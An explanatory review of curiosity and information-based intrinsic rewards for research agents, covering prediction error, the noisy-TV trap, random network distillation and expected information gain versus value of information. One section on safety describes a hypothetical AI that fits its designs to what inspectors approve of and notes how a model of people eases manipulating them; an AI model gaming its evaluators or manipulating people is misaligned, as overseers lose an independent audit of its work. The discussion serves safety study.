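# Curiosity, compression progress and learning progress as research drives without human goals

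## What a research drive without human goals would have to do

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation means rewarding an algorithm for something about its own learning instead of for success at a task that a person set. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (an agent) tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Usually a person decides what earns the reward, such as points in a game, a passed test or a rater's approval. An intrinsic reward depends instead on the agent's own history, and may rise when an observation contradicts the agent's predictions, when those predictions improve, or when the agent does something unlike what it did before. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built such systems from 1990 on and called the approach artificial curiosity. In *Driven by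 Compression Progress* (2008), he argued that scientists work on the same principle, choosing experiments in the hope of finding simple new laws behind the results.

Research involves both answering given questions and coming up with good ones. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* and observe that developers of language-model agents have worked mostly on answering. Mathematics in 2026 shows the same pattern. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, cites an OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, and Anthropic's model Claude, which wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. In both cases the goal was set before the model started. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and which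 definitions to write down, and Gangloff expects that choice to become the bottleneck as machines produce conjectures faster than anyone can read them.

The subject here is the second job. The two jobs overlap slightly. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves programs towards a higher score, picks its own sub-goals. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that as real inquiry on a small scale, but people still supply the problem and the score.

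### The common loop

Most drives of this kind use the same three-part loop. A world model predicts or compresses what the agent observes. A measure turns some change or shortfall in that model into a single number. The policy then chooses actions to raise that number.

On each turn, the policy picks an action, such as a joystick move, a task from a list or a laboratory experiment. The world model compares the world's response with its prediction and adjusts itself. The measure converts the comparison, or the adjustment, into a reward, and the policy updates so that it more often picks the kinds of actions that produced high rewards. The methods differ mainly in which measure they use.

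A materials example from Amayuelas and colleagues shows what the loop adds beyond generating varied hypotheses. One agent generates many different hypotheses about a new material, tests them in arbitrary order and appends the failures to its notes. Another keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every candidate experiment, runs the most informative experiment, and revises the hypotheses before choosing again. Both agents act, observe and may keep a memory, but only the second uses expected learning to choose its next experiment.

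In such a loop, the intrinsic reward for an observation shrinks as the world model learns it, whereas a win in chess is worth the same the hundredth time. The shrinking reward moves the agent on to new material, but it also makes training harder, because the agent's own learning keeps changing the reward its policy is trained to maximize. The loop by itself also determines very little about what the agent studies. Schmidhuber says that his framework fixes the objective and leaves open which compressor and which learning algorithm to use. Two agents in the same laboratory, with different world models, could therefore earn their rewards from quite different experiments.

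### Why leave human goals out

The oldest motive for building such a drive is to save the labour of designing rewards. Reinforcement learning works best when the reward is dense, meaning that the agent is rewarded for each small step in the right direction, and somebody has to design those rewards. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) begin by arguing that doing this by hand for every environment does not scale. It is even harder for an open scientific question, because nobody knows the intermediate steps.

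Human judgement can also limit what a machine discovers. Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that if an expert rates a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They propose rewards based on measurements of the world, such as carbon dioxide levels or the tensile strength of a material, rather than an intrinsic reward. This removes the expert's prejudgement, but a human still sets the goal because a user steers which measurements count. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is also dropping human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investor Sequoia Capital describes a learner with no pretraining and hopes it will invent branches of mathematics that nobody thought to ask about, though it has not yet done so.

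Pursuing a goal directly can also make it harder to reach. In evolutionary computation, a program scores candidate solutions by how close they are to an objective and breeds new ones from the best. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that this score may steer the search into a dead end, a problem researchers call deception. If every path to the objective first leads away from it, selecting for closeness will reject the candidates that could lead to it.

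The remaining motive comes from AI safety and concerns models of people more than goals. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an advanced AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Engineers test it on invented city data, and the designs look good. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may have fitted the designs to the inspectors, much as a student might revise from past exam papers instead of the material. A high mark then reveals less about what the student knows. If the AI has no model of people, a good-looking design is better evidence of a good design. Kumar and Garrabrant call this safeguard, which is lost when the AI models people, an independent audit.

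Their second argument is about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a machine that maximises the opposite of puzzle-solving seems less dangerous than one that maximises the opposite of what people value. Manipulating people is also much easier with a good psychological model of them.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, develops the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. Such a model might still be worth building for problems such as protein folding. But it could not help make later systems safe, because that work requires thinking about humans, so it might advance technology faster than safety. Kumar and Garrabrant raise the related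 problem that it is unclear how to direct a system toward useful work when it knows nothing about what people want, though they do not present their case as decisive.

Less of this carries over to curiosity than one might think. An agent with an intrinsic reward doesn't need people to judge its work, but it may still study them. People behave in regular, learnable ways, so an agent rewarded for finding regularities can earn reward by modelling them. Only restricting its environment or data prevents this. The loop also produces an agent that acts to increase its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) sets out a related proposal, *Scientist AI*, that removes this feature. It pairs a world model that generates causal theories with an inference machine that uses them to answer questions but does not choose the questions. The design minimises both goals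 and the ability to act.

### Entropy, divergence and description length

Three quantities from information theory recur in the measures. All of them come out in bits when the logarithms have base 2.

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a source. With p for the probability of each outcome, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a source with ten equally likely outcomes has about 3.32 bits. High entropy says nothing about whether a source is worth studying, since pure randomness has as much of it as any source with the same outcomes can have.

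The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the distance from one probability distribution to another. For beliefs P after an experiment and Q before it,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂ (P/Q).

Suppose an agent considers two rival hypotheses equally likely, and an experiment moves the odds to 90 against 10. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. (Unlike an everyday distance, it depends on the direction of measurement, and the reverse direction gives 0.74 bits.) Even if the instrument gives a strange reading, an experiment that leaves the odds even scores zero.

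Description length is the number of bits it takes to write data down. If a model gives an event probability p, the best possible code for that model uses −log₂ p bits to record it. An observation therefore takes 3 bits under a model that gives it a probability of 1/8, but only 1 bit under a better model that gives it 1/2. Schmidhuber applies this idea to physics. Once an observer assumes Newton's law of gravity, the paths of falling apples become highly probable and their codes short. A fair count also includes the bits needed to state the model, because otherwise a copy of the data could pass for an explanation of it. The count also depends on the observer's compressor. For example, the digits of π look random to any simple statistical predictor, although a short program generates them all.

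### Four activities

The drives can be compared using an invented example in which an agent can spend its time on any of four activities. The agent records its prediction error, the share of its predictions that turn out wrong, over two successive periods.

| Activity | Error, first period | Error, second period | What more study would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching white noise, a screen of random dots | 0.50 | 0.50 | Nothing, since there is no rule to find |
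| Repeating a mastered task | 0.02 | 0.02 | Almost nothing new |
| Memorising an arbitrary table | 0.40 | 0.20 | The contents of that table |
| Working out a hard physical law | 0.45 | 0.40 | Predictions for many cases outside the experiment |

A physicist would choose the law, but the error columns give little support for that choice. In the first period the law looks much like noise, and in the second it has improved by a quarter as much as the table. The law is valuable for cases the agent has not met yet, which error on the activity itself does not measure. Each drive turns figures like these, or the beliefs and descriptions behind them, into a score, and the agent spends its time on the activity with the highest score.

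### Three ways to fail

Noise was the first problem researchers noticed. An agent whose reward grows with surprise can stay in front of a source of unpredictable input, which the literature calls a noisy TV, and collect reward forever while learning nothing. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent able to cause random events itself can also collect reward without making any progress, and they demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze.

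Triviality is harder to catch because the agent does learn. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. The agent can fail at, practise and master each arrangement, so a filter that admits only learnable tasks admits them all. For their experiments in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, they deliberately created such tasks by turning "collect wood" into "collect N wood", with N from 2 to 10. The arbitrary table in the example above is also a case of triviality.

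An agent that can write the table itself has a self-generated puzzle, a problem of its own making whose solution raises its reward and teaches it little about anything else. The danger is that the agent can always write another table, while the world holds only a limited number. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, collects several cases. An agent that earns reward for influence over its later observations, and that has a notebook, may learn to fill it with random symbols. An agent that earns reward for information can keep throwing a die and gain about 2.58 bits per throw. Two agents can exchange arbitrary messages, each making the other's replies predictable. Belikov calls the general pattern "camping on a toy", thinks it affects every reward based on information, and doubts that any change to the agent will cure it. The proposed remedy is a world in which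 energy runs out, so that an agent cannot stay with any toy indefinitely.

Problems that an agent sets itself can still teach it something useful, however. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left AI coding assistants on a simulated island for thirty hours at a time with no assigned task. In its thirteenth hour, one agent tested whether a block flies higher when thrown in mid-jump than from the ground, and found that it does. From the fifteenth hour, it mostly laid the same twelve cubes in a different pattern every hour. The researchers then set four measurable goals, such as building a tall tower in limited time, and agents with island experience generally beat those without it. Nothing in the activity log identifies the throwing as physics or the patterns as decoration, so it took a test the agents had not chosen to show that some of what they had learned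 was useful.

### In what sense a drive can be human-free

In the narrow sense, "without human goals" describes only the reward, which is calculated without any person's judgment of the result. Belikov counts a reward as intrinsic if calculating it uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment.

The agents of Burda and colleagues meet that standard, but they also show that meeting it may not keep out human judgement about what is worth doing. The researchers ran curiosity-only agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and hid the score. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it leaks information about the goal. In Breakout, for example, a reward for staying alive is enough to produce a high score. With the best method of encoding the screen, the curious agents still scored higher than random play in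 75% of the Atari games. One explanation the researchers offer is that game designers are good at guiding players through the task. If so, human judgement reached the agents through the design of the games rather than through a reward.

Human influence also enters in other ways. AutoDiscovery chooses its own hypotheses by how far the results shift a language model's beliefs, but people supply the datasets. Zhang and colleagues avoid trivial tasks by asking a language model which tasks humans would find interesting, and they cut the chance of practising one judged boring by a factor of a thousand. The assistants on the island had learned from human writing before they arrived, and in most runs a text file described them as curious and easily bored.

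A strictly human-free drive would also do without human choices of variables, instruments, starting problems and training data. None of the systems that Amayuelas and colleagues examined comes close, since none comes up with what it tries to predict entirely on its own. This standard may be unattainable because, as Kumar and Garrabrant note, even a highly abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who designed it.

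## Rewarding prediction error, and the trap of noise

The simplest curiosity reward pays the agent for predicting badly. In 1990 Schmidhuber built an agent whose world model was a recurrent neural network, a type of network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The network predicted the next sensory input from everything the agent had observed and done so far, and the agent's reward was proportional to the network's error. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this reward as

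r = ‖ŝ − s‖,

where ŝ is the predicted observation, s is the one that arrives, and the bars stand for the distance between them. A large error should mark a place where the model still has something to learn. Schmidhuber later described this as optimistic, because it assumes that the predictor will improve wherever its error is high.

The assumption fails for white noise. Of the four activities in the earlier example, the screen of random dots has the highest error in both periods, 0.50, so an agent that follows this rule watches it. Watching never lowers the error, so the agent never leaves. Without the screen, the agent would study the physical law in both periods, because its error is the second highest, at 0.45 and then 0.40. Rewarding error can therefore work well in a world with little randomness, such as the video games where it has had its best-known successes.

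Improving the agent's model does not stop it from seeking noise. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues define the reward as surprisal, the code length −log p of what the agent observes. With a perfect model, the average surprisal equals the entropy of the source, so an agent that knew the exact odds of coins and ten-sided dice would still prefer the dice. An agent with a weak model can also be trapped by events that only look random to it, because they follow a rule too complex for the model or depend on something out of sight.

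Schmidhuber's own remedy, in 1991, was to reward improvement in the predictor instead of its error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) knew of no computationally feasible way to measure such improvement, so in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* they kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the model had to predict.

### Predicting only what the agent can influence

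Their example of a trap is a tree in a breeze. An agent that predicts pixels will never predict the position of every leaf correctly, so it stays curious about the leaves even though they don't affect it. They argue that a good model should cover whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but not the leaves.

Their intrinsic curiosity module tries to learn this distinction with three networks. An encoder turns each screen into a shorter list of numbers, called features. An inverse model receives the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. The encoder and the inverse model learn together, and since leaves are no help in guessing the action, the encoder has no reason to represent them. A forward model then predicts the features of the next screen from the current features and the action. The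 reward is the forward model's squared error,

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where φ(s′) stands for the features of the next screen, φ̂(s′) for the prediction, and η for a constant that sets the scale.

With no reward from the game, an agent trained this way crossed a large part of the first level of Super Mario Bros., then explored later levels faster than an agent that started from scratch. In VizDoom, a three-dimensional shooting game, it learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls, and still did so on a new map with different textures. A year later, Burda and colleagues got further in Mario by training a curiosity-driven agent on 2,048 copies of the game in parallel. The agent used features from an untrained random network instead of learned ones. It discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Pong, one agent controlled both paddles and learned to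 keep the ball in play for so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

The module's filter is better suited to games than to science. The inverse model needs only the features that reveal the agent's last action, and Burda and colleagues warn that such features may miss important things the agent cannot immediately affect. An astronomer cannot affect Jupiter's orbit, for example, so training the inverse model would not lead the module to represent it.

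### A television in a maze

Noise that the agent can cause differs from noise it can't control, such as leaves moving in the wind. Burda and colleagues had not seen curious agents get stuck in their games, so they built an environment where they should. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and earned a single reward for reaching the farthest room. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Without a curiosity reward, the agent didn't reach the goal in any trial, but with one added it typically learned to reach it every time.

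The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine. The television slowed learning, and Burda and colleagues call the slowdown drastic, though they show it only as learning curves and don't give a single figure. In long enough runs, some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently, but in this experiment they also received a reward for reaching it, which gave them an incentive to leave the television.

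The slowdown affected agents with both inverse-model and random features. The filter fails because the agent has a remote control. The inverse model must detect that the picture changed to infer that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder learns to represent the picture. The forward model must then predict the next channel, which is random. The agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears, and the module handles both as if the agent could influence them.

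### Imitating a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, stopped asking the agent to predict what happens next. They use two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network practises on the screens the agent visits and tries to produce the same list. The reward is its squared error,

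r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers have no meaning, but a network usually imitates them more accurately on inputs similar to those it was trained on, so a large error signals an unfamiliar screen. The researchers checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training set grew.

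"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" bases its design on the reasons predictions fail. The predictor may have seen too few similar cases, the right answer may be random, the predictor may lack the necessary information or capacity, or training may go wrong. Only a shortage of similar cases indicates novelty. In random network distillation, the right answer is never random because the target always gives the same output for the same screen. The predictor can in principle represent that output because it has the same architecture as the target.

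The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that very rarely rewards the player. Its first level has 24 rooms. With no access to the score, the agent consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. When the researchers added the game score to the curiosity reward, the agent averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player. At the time no other method had beaten the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

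A comparison agent that predicted the next screen averaged only 400 points, and its behaviour revealed an unplanned noisy TV. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers had the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the new one. Near a doorway, the agent therefore could not know whether its next step would take it through. It went back and forth between two rooms, collecting reward from the uncertainty.

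OpenAI called random network distillation immune to the noisy TV, but later tests contradict this. The target network's output for any given screen is fixed, but static keeps producing new screens that the predictor hasn't been trained on. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a simulated grid where half the cells display random dots. When the two networks received the agent's position, the world model learned the predictable half fairly well. When they received the dots instead, the agent drifted into the random half and the model learned almost nothing about the predictable half. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so whether noise could trap the agent depended on which input a person had chosen.

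### Separating randomness from ignorance

Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more data would reduce it and *aleatoric* if no amount of data would. A curious agent should seek epistemic uncertainty, but the error it observes mixes the two. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, estimate the random part and subtract it:

r = (s − ŝ)² − ησ̂²,

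averaged over the parts of the observation. Here σ̂² is the model's own estimate of how far its prediction will miss because of randomness. The training formula divides each squared error by this estimate and adds a penalty for large estimates. The model therefore benefits from a large estimate only where its errors persist. In small grid mazes with a television that the agent could trigger, this agent kept exploring, whereas one rewarded for raw error did not.

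However, the model takes time to learn the estimate, and noise still earns reward until it does. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured this delay on pairs of digit images in which the second image was either a copy of the first or a random digit. The earlier method needed about 400 training steps before both kinds of pair stopped earning reward. Their own method, learning progress monitoring, needed about 150 and gave similar rewards to both from the start.

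Learning progress monitoring returns to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. One network predicts the next observation. Another, the error model, learns how large the first network's error usually was before its latest update, for each situation and action. The reward is

r = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now).

On static the two terms are equal on average, so the agent gets no reward from watching it. The averaging matters because, as Hou and colleagues prove, comparing the new error with that of a single earlier model can make the reward negative even while the model is gaining information.

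They tested learning progress monitoring on a version of MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and returned random readings. They measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent visited. Adding the control reduced coverage from 90.9% to 12.8% for curiosity with inverse-model features, from 45.5% to 28.0% for random network distillation, and from 76.5% to 67.0% for learning progress monitoring. Without the noise, four of the six rival methods explored more than learning progress monitoring. With it, the best rival covered 61.0%, and learning progress monitoring's lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The contrast was sharper in the Atari results. In a version of Space Invaders where doing nothing replaced the screen with a random photograph, learning progress monitoring's score fell by 3.9%, while the method that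 had done best on the normal game lost its entire score.

Bhaskara and Wang look ahead to the error that will remain after training. They begin with the total improvement that each update brings across everything the agent has visited. Computing this directly would take more work at every step. But when future rewards count as much as present ones, the sum over a whole training run simplifies, because the error after one update is also the error before the next, and the intermediate terms cancel. Each visit then contributes

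r = (error now) − (error at the end of training).

The final error is unknown in advance, so another network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors left after each update. If the critic underestimates the noise in a place, the agent keeps returning there, which provides the data needed to correct the estimate.

Their grid has 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same 200 black or white dots, while each cell in the other half shows new random dots at every visit. The table gives the world model's average error on the predictable half after 35,000 steps. Predicting grey for every dot would produce an error of about 7.07.

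| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Error above the true noise level, which a real agent would not know | 1.74 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Visiting rarely seen cells | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the dots | 6.84 |
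| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |

Rewarding raw prediction error did far worse than moving at random, as did most of the alternatives that do not model the noise. Rewarding the drop in error after a single update also did worse than random movement, because one noisy comparison is a poor estimate of progress. The critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after only about 400 steps. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the critic only on this grid, so it is not known whether it works as well on camera images or in complex games.

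Some newer methods avoid noise partly because a person has already identified it. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes an agent in a world of randomly moving butterflies. The agent's novelty count includes its position, its action and the number of living butterflies, but not the butterflies' positions. The paper acknowledges that its two environments do not test active noise avoidance, and random network distillation solved both while observing everything. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent visited every state of a 256 × 256 grid that contained a noisy television. Full coverage shows that the television did not trap the agent permanently, though it may still have attracted the agent.

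### Learnable trivia

Even an agent that knew the noise level exactly would not reliably choose the physical law. In the four-activity example, white noise now scores 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, and the mastered task also scores zero if its remaining error is irreducible. The arbitrary table, which the agent can memorise completely, scores 0.40 and then 0.20. If the agent's model could eventually predict the law perfectly, the law would score 0.45 and then 0.40, and the agent would study it. But if the model is too simple to get the error below 0.38, the law scores only 0.07 and then 0.02, and the agent memorises the table.

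Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that a limited model's estimate of the noise level includes errors that a better model could remove. They regard this as an efficient use of limited capacity, which is reasonable if the aim is to train that model. In research, however, the agent may dismiss a deep regularity as noise because its model cannot yet capture it.

A more powerful model does not solve the problem of trivia either. A single frozen frame of white noise starts with an error of 0.50, and the agent can reduce that to zero by memorising it, so at first the frame scores higher than a perfectly learnable law. Once the agent has learned that frame, another one is just as attractive. In the grid experiment, something close to this counts as success, because the predictable half consists of fixed patterns of dots, each a shifted copy of its neighbour's.

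Agents in games have behaved similarly. Once the random network distillation agent had collected the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that it kept seeking such dangerous moments because they were rare in its experience. In Bowling, a curious agent that predicted the next screen played better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI thinks the agent was drawn to the scoreboard, which flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. If so, it bowled well only because the game's designers had linked the flashing to good play.

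## Expected information gain and the value of information

Prediction error can be calculated only after an observation arrives, but a scientist who can run only one experiment has to compare the candidates beforehand. Statisticians were working on that problem well before anyone built a curious agent. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment with the largest expected information gain (EIG), the average reduction in uncertainty about chosen unknowns. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) note in *Optimal experimental design* that the calculation was mostly too demanding for the computers of the time. EIG is now the most common criterion for choosing experiments by how informative they would be.

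### From uncertainty to mutual information

To calculate EIG, an experimenter needs a list of unknowns θ, prior beliefs p(θ) about them, and a model p(y | θ) that gives the probability of each outcome y for every possible value of the unknowns. An outcome changes the beliefs from p(θ) to p(θ | y), and the information gained is the drop in entropy, H(θ) − H(θ | y). Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so EIG averages the drop over the outcomes that the model predicts:

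EIG = H(θ) − Σ p(y) H(θ | y).

Writing both entropies as sums over the joint probability p(θ, y) and combining the logarithms gives

EIG = Σ p(θ, y) log₂ [p(θ | y) / p(θ)].

Since p(θ | y) equals p(θ, y) / p(y), this is the same as

EIG = Σ p(θ, y) log₂ [p(θ, y) / (p(θ) p(y))],

which is the mutual information between the unknowns and the outcome. It is zero when the two are independent. It is also symmetric: on average, the outcome reduces uncertainty about the unknowns by exactly as much as knowing the unknowns would reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

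EIG, the expected drop in entropy, is also the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and before the experiment. For a single result, the two can differ a lot. Suppose a researcher gives a drug a 10% chance of working, and a promising result raises that to 50%. The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so by Lindley's measure the researcher has lost 0.53 bits of information. The divergence is 0.74 bits, because the researcher's beliefs have changed a lot. Some language-model agents use the divergence for a single result, called Bayesian surprise, to choose hypotheses.

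### Two experiments

In 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed a different measure, which starts from a decision that somebody has to make. The value of information (VOI) is the best expected payoff with the data minus the best expected payoff without it:

VOI = Σ p(y) max E[payoff | y] − max E[payoff],

where each maximum runs over the available decisions. Karvanen, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal design of observational studies*, give the general version, which also covers people who dislike risk: VOI is the price at which buying the data leaves the decision-maker exactly as well off as deciding without it. Apart from the cost of the data, VOI is never negative, since the decision-maker can ignore the result. It is positive only if some possible result would change the decision.

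An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Experiment A reveals how a fair coin landed, and no decision depends on the result. Experiment B reveals for certain whether a drug works, and the prior probability that it works is 0.1. Using the drug has a payoff of 100 if it works and −20 if it doesn't, while not using it has a payoff of 0.

Without experiment B, using the drug has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, so the best decision is not to use it. With the experiment, the doctor uses the drug only in the one case in ten where it works, for an expected payoff of 0.1 × 100 = 10.

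| | A: the coin | B: the drug |
|---|---|---|
| EIG | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Best expected payoff without the result | 0 | 0 |
| Best expected payoff with the result | 0 | 10 |
| VOI | 0 | 10 |

An agent that maximises EIG runs experiment A, and one that maximises VOI runs experiment B.

The measures can also diverge within a single question. If the drug's prior chance of working were 0.5, the experiment would yield one bit, but its VOI would still be 10, because the doctor would use the drug even without a trial. EIG peaks at a prior of 0.5, where the doctor is most uncertain, whereas VOI peaks at 16.7 when the prior is 1/6, where the doctor is indifferent between using the drug and not using it.

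VOI can miss useful experiments when an agent scores them one at a time. Suppose the only available test of the drug is right 60% of the time. One positive result raises the chance that the drug works from 0.1 to about 0.14, still below the 1/6 needed to justify using it, so a single test can't change the decision and its VOI is zero. Two positive results raise the chance to 0.2, which is enough, and the pair of tests has a VOI of 0.72. An agent that only looks one test ahead will never run the first one. EIG gives the first test a positive score of about 0.01 bits. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) also points out that the expected gains from successive steps add up to the expected gain from the whole series, provided that the experimenter updates every part of the model along the way. For VOI to handle such cases, the agent has to evaluate the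 whole plan instead of each test.

### A forecaster paid by the logarithm

José Bernardo showed in 1979 that EIG implicitly contains a payoff, though it looks like the more neutral measure because none appears in its formula. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) explains the result through a forecaster whose only decision is which probabilities to report for the unknowns. A scoring rule then sets the forecaster's payment according to the report and the truth. Statisticians call such a rule proper if honest reporting earns the highest expected payment.

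The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule that gives a forecaster log₂ of the probability they assigned to the truth. Someone who says 50% for each side of the coin scores log₂ 0.5 = −1 whichever way it landed. After experiment A they can assign the truth a probability of 1 and score 0, an improvement of 1. For the drug, an honest forecaster expects to score 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = −0.47 before experiment B and 0 after it. In general, the expected score is −H(θ) without the data and −Σ p(y) H(θ | y) with it, and the difference is the EIG. EIG is therefore the VOI for a forecaster whose utility is the logarithmic score.

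Other scores produce other measures of information. If we replace the logarithm with a squared-error penalty, experiment A is worth 0.25 and experiment B 0.09, so the coin's advantage grows from about two to one to nearly three to one. In *Action-BED*, Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) prove that every proper scoring rule gives the optimal way to collect data for at least one decision problem, and that every decision problem that meets certain technical conditions has a matching scoring rule. Choosing a measure of uncertainty therefore means choosing a kind of task, even if no one has stated it.

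For a research drive without human goals, this means that maximising EIG is itself a goal. It is an unusual goal because it doesn't depend on the subject, so a bit of information about the coin counts as much as a bit about the drug. Someone who thinks medicine matters more than coins has to express that elsewhere, most obviously in the list of unknowns.

### Which unknowns are on the list

EIG measures information about θ, and someone has to choose what θ contains. The agent in the earlier example can memorise an arbitrary table or work out a physical law. If it considers eight candidate laws equally likely, no experiment can give it more than 3 bits about which is right. A table of 100 random yes-or-no entries holds 100 bits, so if θ includes both the law and the entries, the agent can gain far more information from the table. If a person removes the entries from θ, studying the table has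 an EIG of zero.

Scientists routinely exclude some unknowns from the list of what they want to learn. An astronomer's model may need a detector's background rate or its uncertain efficiency, neither of which is of scientific interest. In *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Loredo describes how to average over these nuisance parameters, so that their uncertainty affects the predictions but learning about them doesn't count towards the information gain. The list can also include things other than parameters. Rainforth and colleagues give as examples the location of a function's maximum, the output of an algorithm and a model's future predictions. The calculation requires only a way to simulate the unknowns and the outcomes together.

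Rossa and colleagues showed in an experiment how much it can matter what the information is about. An algorithm had to recognise a handwritten digit from five small, noisy patches, each 5 pixels square, choosing each patch after seeing the ones before. On new digits, choosing patches at random gave 71.4% correct answers. A method that maximised information about the whole image gave 81.8%, and a related method that maximised information about the label gave 95.1%. Much of the information in an image concerns the exact shape of the strokes, and the whole-image method chose patches for that information even where it did not help to tell a 3 from an 8.

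The two methods also estimate information differently, so the target may not explain the entire gap. Rossa and colleagues trained a third method directly on the classification loss, and it reached 97.4%. That loss is the logarithmic score for the label, so minimising it should in theory also maximise information about the label. The third method's lead over the one that scored 95.1% must therefore come from easier optimisation. EIG is hard to optimise because it averages a nonlinear function of another average, and simple sampling gives biased estimates of it.

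### When bits are enough

The case for EIG is strongest in basic science, where nobody can write down a payoff. Loredo observes that decision theory is more prominent in econometrics and biometrics, where decisions have obvious costs and benefits. A physicist or astronomer usually wants to report what the data imply for each hypothesis, and readers may use the report for purposes nobody has thought of yet. Lindley wrote that the goal of such experiments "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge" (quoted in *Active Inference with People*, 2026).

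VOI handles this situation badly. In the example, experiment A has no value because no decision depends on the coin, and much basic research would also have scored zero when scientists began it. VOI can't count a later use until someone lists the decision it would affect. EIG doesn't need such a list. It also stays the same when the model's parameters are expressed in other units or combinations, whereas the older criteria based on Fisher information can then rank experiments differently.

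The argument for VOI is that some bits matter more than others. Clinical trials and policy choices are the usual examples, but Rossa and colleagues show the effect in a simulated physics experiment. Their algorithm pushes a pendulum 50 times, choosing each push based on the motion so far, and a network then estimates three unknown physical properties of the pendulum. They trained the same algorithm with each of three losses: plain squared error, an error measure that rewards very precise estimates, and a weighted squared error in which some properties count more than others. Errors are in thousandths, and lower is better.

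| Trained on | Plain error | Weighted error | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.68 |
| Precision-rewarding error | 7.2 | 4.8 | 3.99 |
| Weighted error | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.33 |

The version trained on the weighted error gained the least information of the three but did best on the properties that counted. Each version uses the same loss to train its estimator and its pushes, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better data. In a harder task with two linked pendulums, a method that maximised EIG ended with nearly twice the squared error of a method trained to reduce that error. The EIG method also seemed to gather more information, although the estimated ranges overlap.

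Neither argument establishes what a machine should do when it has no user. VOI requires a payoff, and supplying one would give a human goal to a machine meant to work without them. EIG doesn't require a payoff, but without one it provides no basis for preferring the drug to the coin.

### Noise and wrong models

EIG has a clear advantage over prediction error when it comes to the noisy TV. Because mutual information is symmetric, the formula can also start from the outcome:

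EIG = H(y) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ).

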